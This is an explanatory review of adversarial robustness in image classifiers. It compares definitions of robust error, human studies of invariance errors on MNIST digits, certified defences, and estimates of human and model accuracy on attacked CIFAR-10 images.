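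The usual definition doesn't have this difficulty, because each training label automatically applies to the whole ball. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that learning under it requires no more data than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. If some classifier in the chosen class has zero robust error, the number of training examples needed is at most proportional to

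$$\frac{d+\log(1/\beta)}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the robust error that the learner may still have, $\beta$ is the probability that learning fails, and $d$ is a standard measure of how flexible the class is. The size and shape of the ball don't appear in the formula.

Gourdeau also studied which kinds of oracle would help under the exact-in-the-ball definition. One kind labels individual points near the training examples. With this oracle, learning some very simple rules still takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with the attacker's budget. A stronger oracle checks a whole ball and returns a point where the classifier is wrong, if there is one. Robust learning becomes possible if this oracle checks balls as large as the attacker's budget, but for many classes it remains impossible if the balls are any smaller. People who label altered photographs one at a time are like the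 weaker oracle, because nobody can inspect a whole ball of photographs.

Assumptions about the true labels can sometimes replace an oracle. Balcan and colleagues designed learners that guarantee an answer only where all classifiers that fit the training data agree. In the worked example, suppose the learner knows that there is a single boundary and that the labelled inputs closest to it are a "low" at 0.48 and a "high" at 0.53. It can then guarantee its answers everywhere outside that gap, including on altered inputs. The guarantee fails if the assumption of a single boundary is false, and nobody has a comparably simple description of what makes a picture show a dog.

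Other researchers try to estimate from the training data where labels change. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the perturbation budget should vary from one input to the next. They prove that for some data, a fixed budget that is even slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs. They propose measuring the distance from each training example to the nearest one with a different label and allowing perturbations of up to half that distance. The allowed regions around examples with different labels then can't overlap.

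Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, also consider a perturbation's direction, measuring how far it moves an image towards training images of other classes. The perturbations they allow can therefore include heavy blur that leaves the label intact and exclude equally large changes that lead to another class.

Both methods assume that the training images show where people's labels change, but the experiments with robust models give some reason to doubt this. Blending in part of another animal's photograph had no effect on people's answers, while equally large perturbations from a robust model changed most of them. The smallest change to an image that makes people label it differently may therefore not move it towards any photograph in the training set.

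### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Several theorists had concluded that a classifier can't be both highly accurate and highly robust. Suggala and colleagues attribute this conclusion to the usual definition of robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every input within a small distance of the original. If two nearby inputs really belong to different classes, an accurate classifier has to change its answer between them, and this definition counts that change as a weakness.

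They consider a learner that minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

$$R(f)+\lambda R_{\text{adv}}(f)$$

where $R$ is ordinary error, $R_{\text{adv}}$ is label-preserving risk with ordinary error subtracted, and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much robustness matters. They assume that the oracle is Bayes optimal, which means that it always gives the most probable label. Their main theorem is that every classifier that minimises the sum is then Bayes optimal too, whatever the value of $\lambda$. There is no conflict, because the learner never has to give up accuracy for robustness.

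For simple error counts, the oracle minimises both terms at once because it has the lowest possible ordinary error and no label-preserving perturbation changes its label. The result therefore follows almost directly from the definition. It also requires whoever sets the true label to agree with the training labels. If careful viewers set the true label but hurried ones labelled the training set, the two terms could favour different classifiers. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict can return when the oracle isn't Bayes optimal.

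They also prove that the usual definition causes no conflict if the data satisfy a margin condition, meaning that practically no natural input lies within the budget of a point with a different true label. Without this margin, giving robustness enough weight makes the best classifier less accurate. In the worked example, with $\lambda=2$ and the usual definition, the perfect classifier's total is $0+2\times 0.20=0.40$. A boundary at 0.6 gives $0.10+2\times 0.10=0.30$, so minimizing the total selects a classifier that mislabels a tenth of the inputs.

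Whether photographs have enough margin depends on the budget. Gourdeau considers the condition plausible for CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs look very different, but less plausible for handwritten digits, because a small stroke can turn one digit into another. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10 fails the condition at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, or about 25 steps. They leave open whether it holds at commonly used budgets, a question that can be settled only by having people check altered images.

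Adversarial training can still be needed despite their theorem, because ordinary training only approximates the Bayes optimal classifier it aims for, and a close approximation can still be vulnerable to small perturbations. Suggala and colleagues construct a classifier that puts tiny weights on many irrelevant features. Its ordinary error is within two percentage points of the best possible, yet small label-preserving perturbations make it misclassify at least 95% of inputs. Changing the definition removes the false alarms near real boundaries, but it still counts as a failure when a model labels a panda a gibbon after an invisible change.

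### Wrong labels in adversarial training

Adversarial training gives each altered image the label of its source image, so the model learns from a wrong label whenever the alteration changes the true one. In the worked example, an attacker could push every training input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the true boundary, leaving a fifth of the training examples with the wrong label.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that attacks on photographs change the true label more subtly. They treat the true label as a set of probabilities, one for each class, and an attack makes the original class less probable while the assigned label stays the same. Suppose a group of identical images are certainly cats, and an attack lowers the probability of "cat" to 90%. If every image keeps the label "cat", about 10% of the labels are wrong.

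Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\left[\frac{2(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{L}-\varepsilon\,\sigma_M\right]-\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\beta)}{2N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, and $q$ is the average probability that an original label was correct. $L$ limits how quickly the true probabilities change as the image changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of those probabilities near the image. The last term accounts for random variation and shrinks as the dataset grows.

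For small budgets, the bound rises with the budget, and it is higher when the original labels were already doubtful. For large budgets, the term with $\sigma_M$ dominates and the bound becomes uninformative. The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the true probabilities and that they curve upwards in every direction, which is a strong assumption. A second theorem covers attacks that use a trained network, but its bound has extra error terms. Neither theorem gives a figure for CIFAR-10, because nobody knows $L$ or the curvatures for real photographs.

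Dong and colleagues use label noise to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising after a certain point in adversarial training while accuracy on perturbed test images falls. Networks often overfit when some training labels are wrong, because they eventually memorise the errors.

Several experiments fit this explanation. When Dong and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, it overfitted clearly on a fixed set of adversarial images with a budget of 16 steps, but not on unaltered images or images with random noise of up to 80 steps. Overfitting in adversarial training also weakened when they used smaller budgets or images with less doubtful labels.

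They then replaced the source labels with soft labels, which they made by taking an adversarially trained network's predictions, making them less confident, and mixing in some of the source label. With source labels, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 47.35% and fell to 41.42% by the end of training. With the soft labels, it peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%.

The improvement is large, but it doesn't prove that the old labels were wrong. A network produced the new labels, and nobody asked people what the altered images showed. Soft labels may also help in other ways, such as by discouraging overconfidence. The test still used source labels, so the higher accuracy means better agreement with the labels that Dong and colleagues had questioned. Their figure of 10% wrong labels also depends on treating the true label as a random draw. If the true label is instead the most probable class,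 the label "cat" is correct for an image that is 90% "cat".

Later work makes it less certain that wrong labels cause the overfitting. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), researchers shuffled the labels of a group of training images that they considered unlearnable, and test accuracy fell just as it had with the original labels. This could mean that the original labels no longer fitted the altered images, or that the images were too hard and the network memorised them whatever their labels. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) confirms that overfitting is milder at 2 steps than at larger budgets, but explains overfitting through the features that networks learn for each class. The effect of the budget therefore doesn't show that wrong labels are the cause.

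### Why the usual definition persists

In 2025 and 2026, most theory and the main benchmarks still use the constant-in-the-ball definition. Hanneke and Shaeiri use it, as do tests with AutoAttack and *Robust Online Learning* (2026), which studies learners that receive examples one at a time. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts an untargeted attack as successful when the model's answer differs from the original label.

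The alternative definitions appear mainly where researchers can define the true label themselves. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) uses the label-preserving definition for a mathematical model in which the true label depends on one direction in the input space. Any perturbation at right angles to that direction leaves the label unchanged, so no one has to judge whether it changed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) sets out several competing definitions and notes that under the usual one even an ideal classifier can have adversarial examples.

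Muthukumar and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as one that preserves the true label, but in the same paper they compute robust accuracy against the source label. They acknowledge that this accuracy measures "stability rather than correctness".

The main reason to keep the usual definition is that it needs no oracle. It also has a mathematical defence, since Balcan and colleagues show that all three definitions agree if no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. A researcher who believes this condition holds for a budget of 8 steps on CIFAR-10 has no reason to use an oracle.

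For some tasks, the source label is the right standard. Diochnos and colleagues call this the corrupted-instance definition, because the aim is to recover the original's label from a corrupted copy. A face-scanning system, for example, has to identify the person who stood in front of the camera, even if someone has altered the file to look like somebody else. Perfect accuracy may still be impossible, because if an attacker can turn photographs of two different people into the same image, no system can determine from that image alone which person was photographed.

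## What goes wrong when a model is made too stable?

Changing about 20 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a handwritten 3 can turn it into a 5. A model trained to ignore changes of that size will still answer "3", and the standard test will mark that correct.

A model makes an invariance error when it keeps its answer although the true label has changed. The more familiar mistake is a sensitivity error, in which the model changes its answer although the true label has stayed the same. Adversarial training is meant to prevent sensitivity errors, but experiments on handwritten digits suggest that it can cause invariance errors.

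### Two kinds of error

The idea of an invariance error came from work on networks that hadn't been made robust. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from its final layer to an image. Only 1,000 of the numbers in that layer, one for each class, determine the answer. They took those 1,000 numbers from one photograph and the rest from a second, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A similar attack worked on ResNet-152, which isn't reversible, so the reversible design wasn't the cause.

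One explanation is that the usual training loss rewards a network for finding features that predict the label but doesn't require it to use all of them. Once a few features are enough, everything else that makes a dog look like a dog can change without affecting the network's prediction.

These pictures could differ from the originals by any amount, which makes the two errors hard to separate. Suppose a network labels a picture of a terrier "goose". That is a sensitivity error if someone made the picture by altering a photograph of a terrier, and an invariance error if they started from a goose. Tramèr and colleagues therefore count only changes within a budget. For an image $x$ that the model classifies correctly, an altered image $x^*$ with $\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$ is

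$$\text{a sensitivity adversarial example if } f(x^*)\neq f(x),$$

$$\text{an invariance adversarial example if } f(x^*)=f(x) \text{ and } \mathcal{O}(x^*)\notin\{\mathcal{O}(x),\bot\}.$$

The first definition relies on the usual assumption that every change within the budget preserves the true label. If that holds, there are no invariance errors within the budget. The second definition excludes images with no proper label, so a model that still outputs "3" after the digit is smudged beyond recognition hasn't made an invariance error.

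A single flaw can cause both errors. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, show this with points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. A point's true class depends only on its distance from the centre, but their classifier ignores ten of the coordinates when calculating it. The classifier still gets almost every test point right. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer will stay the same. The attacker can also slide a point along the outer sphere so that more of its distance lies in the ignored coordinates. The classifier then places it on the inner sphere, although its true class hasn't changed.

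### Why no budget is safe

A budget works well only if the distance it uses matches the true labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image $x$,

$$\mathcal{O}(x_1)=\mathcal{O}(x)\ \text{and}\ \mathcal{O}(x_2)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{dist}(x,x_1)<\operatorname{dist}(x,x_2).$$

The distance measure must place every image of the same class as $x$ closer to $x$ than any image of a different class. The L2 norm doesn't do this. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in L2 norm, but random noise of the same size spread over the whole picture is imperceptible.

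Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Suppose that turning a picture of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple takes a change of size 19. If the training budget is smaller than that, the model doesn't have to withstand noise of size 19 or more, so it might misclassify a noisy picture in which people still see a goldfinch. If the budget is larger, the allowed changes include the one that produces the pineapple, and a model that is stable throughout the budget has to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

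The argument is stronger for large budgets than for small ones. A model that is fully stable within a budget above $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must make an invariance error. With a budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model may make a sensitivity error, but it may also have learned to handle noisy goldfinches anyway. So the "fundamental tradeoff" that Tramèr and colleagues describe limits what stability within a budget can guarantee. It doesn't mean that every possible model must make one of the two errors, since a perfect classifier makes neither.

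A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. Someone with an aligned distance for CIFAR-10 could take one labelled picture from each of the ten classes and give any new picture the label of the nearest one. By the definition of alignment, the nearest would always be the example from the right class, so ten labelled pictures would be enough for a perfect classifier. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two pictures to 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't.

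Alignment in this sense is a very strict requirement, since a photograph of a poodle has to be closer to every other dog photograph than to any cat photograph. A test of small changes needs only a distance that is reliable near each original image, and the proof doesn't rule out such a distance.

### Turning one digit into another

Both teams used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, to test whether real models make invariance errors. They chose it because it was the only image task on which researchers had made models robust to large changes. The 2020 paper extends the 2019 one by allowing larger changes to the images, adding images altered by hand, and testing a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

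Their attack needs no access to a model. It takes a test image, such as an 8, and searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, after trying small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then alters the 8 to look more like the match, in one of two ways:

- One version limits how many pixels change, which is called the L0 norm. It groups the pixels that differ most into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses a generative network to pick the most convincing digit. Successful images differed from the original in about 26 pixels on average.
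- The other version uses the L-infinity norm and moves each pixel towards the match by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of those who labelled an image agreed on a label other than the original. People agreed unanimously on the label for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

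| How the image was made | Limit | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | Few pixels (L0) | 55% |
| Automatically | 0.3 per pixel | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 per pixel | 26% |
| Automatically | 0.4 per pixel | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 per pixel | 88% |

The 55% and 21% may overstate how many images changed label under the 70% rule. Jacobsen and colleagues report the same percentages in the 2019 paper, but under that rule they count 48 of 100 images as changed in the L0 attack and 14 in the attack at 0.3. The percentages probably include images for which a new label was merely the most common answer. The 2020 paper lists 55 images as changed, 34 as unchanged and 18 as undecided for the L0 attack, a total of 107 when there were only 100 images.

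More importantly, the gap between 37% and 88% suggests that the automated attack missed most of the label changes that a budget of 0.4 allows, so its success rates are best read as lower bounds.

### Robust models compared with undefended ones

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the automatically generated images whose label had changed. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on these images, alongside its accuracy in the usual robustness test, which uses the source label. The six include two adversarially trained models and three other published defences.

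| Model | Usual robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 images | Agreement with people, 0.4 images | Agreement with people, L0 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget 2 | 1% | 5% | 19% | 27% |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 8% | 19% | 27% | 38% |
| Analysis by synthesis (ABS) | 8% | 14% | 18% | 58% |
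| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% | 47% |

The undefended model's labels matched people's labels most often on all three sets of images. At 0.3, the labels from the two models with the best robust accuracy never matched people's.

The samples are small, though. Only 21 images changed label at 0.3, so the undefended model's 33% is seven images. The results also depend on which undefended model is used. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images, slightly less than two of the robust models, and on none of the 0.3 images.

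Tramèr and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding the network's design fixed and varying only the training budget. Agreement with people fell as the budget rose, and even models trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than an undefended model did. The harm also extended to larger image changes than the protection did. A model trained at 0.2 had a usual robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it made more invariance errors than an undefended model on the images altered by 0.3.

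A later study by Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, also kept the design fixed. Adversarial training at 0.3 raised the network's usual robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9%, but its agreement with people on hand-altered digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

They then trained on both kinds of altered image at once, which gave 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% agreement. This is a better balance, though neither figure matches the best from training for one goal alone. The training also needed human labels, so ten people labelled 500 altered digits. When the team retrained the undefended network on the same kind of images using the attack algorithm's own labels, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With human labels, it fell only to 95.0%.

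### What a robustness certificate proves

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within the budget can change the model's answer, so nobody has to rely on having tried the right attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tested one with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. For 87% of the test images $x$ with label $y$, the proof guarantees that

$$f(z)=y \quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|_\infty\le 0.4.$$

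On the 100 automatically altered images at that budget, the model gave the source label 96% of the time, so by the usual standard it did even better than promised. But its labels matched people's on only 63% of those images (the paper's introduction rounds this to 60%) and on 12% of the 50 images altered by hand, which is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

We would expect these figures from a model that almost never changes its answer. People gave a new label to 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-altered ones, so the source label could still be right for the remaining 63% and 12%.

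The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same within the budget. To guarantee that the answer is right, it would also have to assume that $\mathcal{O}(z)=y$ throughout the budget, and the human judgements show that this is false for many digits. The certificate therefore limits constant-in-the-ball risk, as defined earlier, but does not limit exact-in-the-ball risk.

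Where the premise fails, the certificate proves that the model is wrong. If the model must answer "3" everywhere within the budget and someone finds a clear 5 there, the model must misclassify that 5. If the 50 hand-altered digits are typical, this applies to at least 75% of the test set, because a group of 87% and a group of 88% must overlap by at least 75%.

### Features that are too robust

A model can ignore a change that turns a 3 into a 5 and still do well on normal test images. Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example in their 2019 paper, a classifier that first turns every pixel fully white or fully black, depending on whether it is above or below half brightness. Nearly all pixels in MNIST are already close to white or black, so this step loses little information and makes the classifier very stable. But an attacker can add strokes just below half brightness that turn a 1 into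 a 4 for a human viewer, and this step will erase them before the classifier labels the image.

Tramèr and colleagues call a feature overly robust if it predicts the label in the dataset and survives large perturbations, but isn't what makes the label true. They illustrate this with a mathematical model in which each input has a hidden class $z$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the following features:

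$$x_1=\frac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1+1/k}{2}\\ -z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right)$$

The true label is the sign of $x_1$. The constant $k$ controls how noisy the other features are. In the real world, $k$ might be 100, and $x_2$ would match the true label only 50.5% of the time, making it almost useless.

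People who assemble datasets tend to leave out odd cases. In the model, this corresponds to lowering $k$ to $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is small. If $\alpha=0.1$, $x_2$ matches the class about 95% of the time. It is also harder to attack than $x_1$, because reversing its sign takes a change of 1, compared with just over 0.5 for $x_1$.

A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is therefore about 95% accurate on the dataset, even against an attacker with a budget of 0.99. But the same attacker can reverse $x_1$, which reverses the true label without changing the classifier's output. The classifier's accuracy under attack is zero when measured against the true label.

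Ordinary training leads to a different problem in this model. The classifier that is most accurate on the dataset also uses the many weak features from $x_3$ onwards. An attacker can reverse its answer without affecting the true label by changing all of these features at once, each by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The weak features are like the fragile but predictive ones that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

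Real digits also have overly robust features. In MNIST, the number of pixels above half brightness predicts 8s fairly well, even after changes of 0.4, though it presumably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8.

Data augmentation, or training on varied copies of each image, can help, but only with features that someone already knows are irrelevant. If $x_2$ is one of them, randomising it during training keeps the model from relying on it. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted each image before adding the perturbation. This made robustness to large budgets harder to achieve, as it should if some of the perturbed images have the wrong label, and the models agreed with people more often. Models trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

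### How far this carries beyond digits

A budget of 0.4 lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 102 steps out of 255, while the usual test on CIFAR-10, a photo benchmark, allows eight. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

The problem also occurs outside images. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examines models that classify the points in a network partly by their connections. The researchers generated artificial networks from known rules, so they could calculate each point's most probable label without asking anyone. In one setting, a commonly used limit on alterations was loose enough to let this label change for 99.4% of the points tested.

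For photographs, whether a change within the budget can alter the true label depends largely on the norm. L2 budgets are more likely to allow small objects to be replaced, because replacing one changes few pixels. An object 20 pixels on a side has 1,200 colour values, and changing each by half its range gives an L2 size of about 17. With an L2 budget of 3, often used to train robust ImageNet models, an attacker could change only 12 pixels by that much. The standard L-infinity budget of 4 steps is too small to replace any object, so a label change within it would have to come from faint alterations across the picture.

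On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training are closer to the size that can make an image look like another class. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) consider a budget of 8 steps safe, but argue that some images begin to look like another class at 16 steps and many do at 32. In one of their examples, a frog looks partly like a deer at 16 steps, but adversarial training would still label it "frog". Raising the training budget from 8 to 16 steps cut a standard adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. Addepalli and colleagues attribute such losses to conflicting labels, but larger perturbations also make the task harder when the labels are right.

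One remedy is to relax the source label for the strongest perturbations by training the model toward a mixture of its prediction for the original image and its prediction for a more heavily altered version. This avoids the cost of human labelling, but it uses the model's own predictions in place of an oracle, so it can't correct a model that is wrong about what the altered image shows.

Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers using perturbations with an L2 budget of 30. That was ten times the budget used to train the model, so the model was not trained to keep its answer the same under perturbations that large. Robust networks were also easier to mislead than people, so they were still too sensitive on those images. The search was bound to favour this result, though, because it selected perturbations that change a model's answer and would never find one that leaves the answer unchanged.

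Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, searched for large changes to an image that barely affect a model's output. They started from one photograph, such as a goose, and changed it step by step towards another, such as a terrier, choosing directions that left the model's confidence in "goose" almost unchanged. The final image looked like the terrier, but the model still classified it as a goose with high confidence. This worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet models, and the changes were far larger than any perturbation budget used in training.

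Which kind of model was worse depended on the measure. The ordinary ResNet-50 accepted images closer to the terrier as "goose". The adversarially trained ResNet-50 stayed confident over more of the region between the goose photograph and pairs of such images, with an average confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary model. Some of that region is close to the goose photograph, where "goose" is the right answer. For a second network design, DeiT-S, average confidence was lower after adversarial training.

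In a related test, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) altered CIFAR-10 images until they became coloured noise, while the attacked model kept its original answer. Adversarial training did nothing to prevent this. The evidence that people couldn't recognise the images comes mainly from other networks and a pilot with five participants. Most of the noisiest images probably have no correct label, so they show that the model can't answer "none of these" more than they show invariance errors.

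There is also evidence that robust models are less permissive overall. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the number of independent directions of variation among the images that a model assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. The figure was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust of 18 networks, and about 10 for natural photographs of a class. The 90% threshold may explain part of the difference between the networks, since robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence even in photographs they classify correctly.

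Tests with people give mixed results. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that differed as much as possible from a starting image while still producing a strong response for the same class in a network. Twenty-five people then tried to name the class from 12 options. When the search maximised differences between pixels, people recognised the robust network's images more often than the ordinary network's, so the robust network was insensitive to changes that also mattered little to people. When it maximised differences in the network's deeper layers, which altered texture and pose, the robust network lost much of that advantage.

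## How much benchmark error comes from images that people also get wrong?

Even the best models fail on about a quarter of the images in the standard CIFAR-10 test, and some of those images may no longer look like the objects named in their source labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to count them by labelling every image that their best model missed. They judged 727 of the 2,629 to be invalid, or 28% of the model's errors. On about 280 of those, most human judges gave the same wrong answer as the model.

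So most of the benchmark error still looks like real error. The 28% is also less certain than it seems, because it is based on three people's judgements of very small pictures.

### Would more training be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues first asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because nobody had trained a big enough model on enough data. They made over 230 training runs with networks of different sizes, using up to 100 million computer-generated images in most of them. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In the simplest case the formula is

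$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and dataset grow, which leaves $E$, the loss that no amount of scaling removes.

The fitted value of $E$, the loss at the plateau, was 0.48. A straight line fitted to the paper's own results, $\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$, converts this loss to an accuracy of 89.8%. By the paper's estimate, getting near that accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

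The formulas were useful even for models performing well below the plateau. They suggested that earlier researchers had used models too large for their datasets, and a model less than a third the size of the previous record holder beat it with the same training compute. The largest model, with 366 million parameters, classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

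### Labelling the missed images

That left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. The model misclassified 632 of them without any attack, so the attack accounts for the other 1,997.

Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 altered images at home or in the office over several days. For each image, they chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered version. The web page they used marked the first image as perturbed, showed a running score, and had no "none of these" option. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the altered images and got 44.12% right.

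An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the source label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid images deceptive, meaning that the model and a majority of the people made the same wrong choice. In the published examples, the attack gave other animals features of birds, deer or dogs. The remaining invalid images are ambiguous, with no clear object.

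The rule is lenient towards the source label. If the source label is "horse", and two people confidently see a dog while the third confidently sees a horse, the image stays in the test. The digit experiment instead put the burden of proof on the new label, and an image counted as changed only if 70% of the judges agreed on that label.

But the rule's result also depends on how many people judge each image. Each added judge might confidently give the source label, so adding judges could shrink the invalid group but not enlarge it. Bartoldson and colleagues also don't report how many of the unaltered images would have failed the same test. Some probably would have, because the images are only 32 pixels across.

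### The corrected score

Removing the invalid images changes the model's score from 7,371 out of 10,000 to

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000-727}=\frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273}\approx 79.49\%$$

This treats deceptive images as if they had never been in the test. But if the people's answer is the true label, the model was right about those images and should get credit for them. Counting the roughly 284 deceptive images as correct and removing only the 443 ambiguous ones gives 7,655 out of 9,557, or 80.1%, which is only a small difference from removing both groups.

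A more serious problem is that AutoAttack stops working on an image once it finds one perturbation that changes the model's answer. If that perturbation makes the image invalid, another within the budget may mislead the model and leave the picture recognisable, but nobody searched for one. Some of the 727 photographs should therefore probably be counted as model failures, and 79.49% overstates the model's performance to that extent.

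The correction also covers only the images on which the model changed its answer or was wrong from the start. Nobody checked what the attack had done to the other 7,371. If any of them now look like something else, the model's unchanged answers still count as correct.

### What "human performance" means here

Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.46%. Nobody labelled the whole set. They assumed that people would get all 7,371 of the model's correct images right and added the people's average score on the rest. If $a$ is that average, then

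$$\frac{7{,}371+2{,}629\,a}{10{,}000}=0.9046,\qquad a\approx 0.637$$

People recognised about 64% of the images the model missed. The paper treats 90.46% as an upper bound on human accuracy, because people would surely make some mistakes on the other images too.

The comparison of 73.71% with 90.46% is lopsided because the perturbations were computed to defeat the model, and any effect on people was incidental. A footnote in the paper says that these figures do not show how people would perform if somebody attacked them directly.

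People would also have made some of these errors without the attack. The judges' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images than on the unaltered versions, and every judge's fell by at least 21%. They got between 85% and 89% of the unaltered versions right, depending on whether the 25% drop is in percentage points or a proportion. The same calculation on those scores gives a "human performance" of 96% to 97% without the attack. So the attack did not cause three or four of the 9.5 points that separate people from a perfect score.

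Even these scores on clean images are a little hard to interpret, because each judge saw the altered picture first. Someone who has just decided that a blur is a frog may stick with "frog" when shown the clean version, or may do better because it is a second look.

Human accuracy rises to 96.46% when the invalid images are removed. This implies that people averaged about 83% on the valid images that the model missed and 14% on the invalid ones, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Invalid images account for about 6.3 of the 9.5 points of human error and valid images for the rest, so the paper's claim that invalid data induce the roughly 10% human error is too strong.

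The deceptive group is the closest thing in the study to a count of images that really changed class, and it makes up about 2.8% of the test set and 11% of the model's errors. Images can be hard to recognise for many reasons, but with nine wrong answers available, tiny pictures alone would not often lead two out of three people to the same wrong answer as the model. Some confusions, such as cat with dog, are likely anyway.

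### Does the plateau match for a reason?

The scaling laws level off at about 90% accuracy, and people also score about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues present this match as support for both estimates. They think scaling stops helping near 90% because the remaining images no longer fit their labels.

The match is less exact than it looks. A second version of their formula, designed to handle poor synthetic data better, gives $E=0.52$, which converts to 86.8% on the same straight line. Both results assume synthetic images as good as real ones. With images from one of the best generators they had, the first version levels off at about 84%. The accuracies were also measured with an attack that uses less compute than AutoAttack and tends to give scores about a point higher.

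The straight-line fit is another weak point. It matches the observed results well, but an accuracy of 74% corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, and the plateau lies far beyond that. If extended, the line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and an impossible 126% at zero, so it must bend somewhere. Nobody knows whether it bends before the loss falls to 0.48.

Even if the plateau is at 90%, the human figure isn't a fixed limit that models could converge on, because it depends on which model the attack targeted. RobustBench lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that gets 0.0% right under AutoAttack. People shown the images from that attack would probably recognise nearly all of them, since perturbations made against ordinary networks rarely change how people label a picture. Human accuracy would then be close to what it is on unaltered photographs. If perturbations mislead people more as models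 become more robust, the human figure will keep changing as models improve.

People's accuracy on these images need not limit a model's. Training and testing both use the original image's label, so a model is rewarded for answering "horse" when a horse has been altered to look like a dog. It could do this by ignoring the change or by detecting traces of the horse that people miss. The most robust digit models did something like this.

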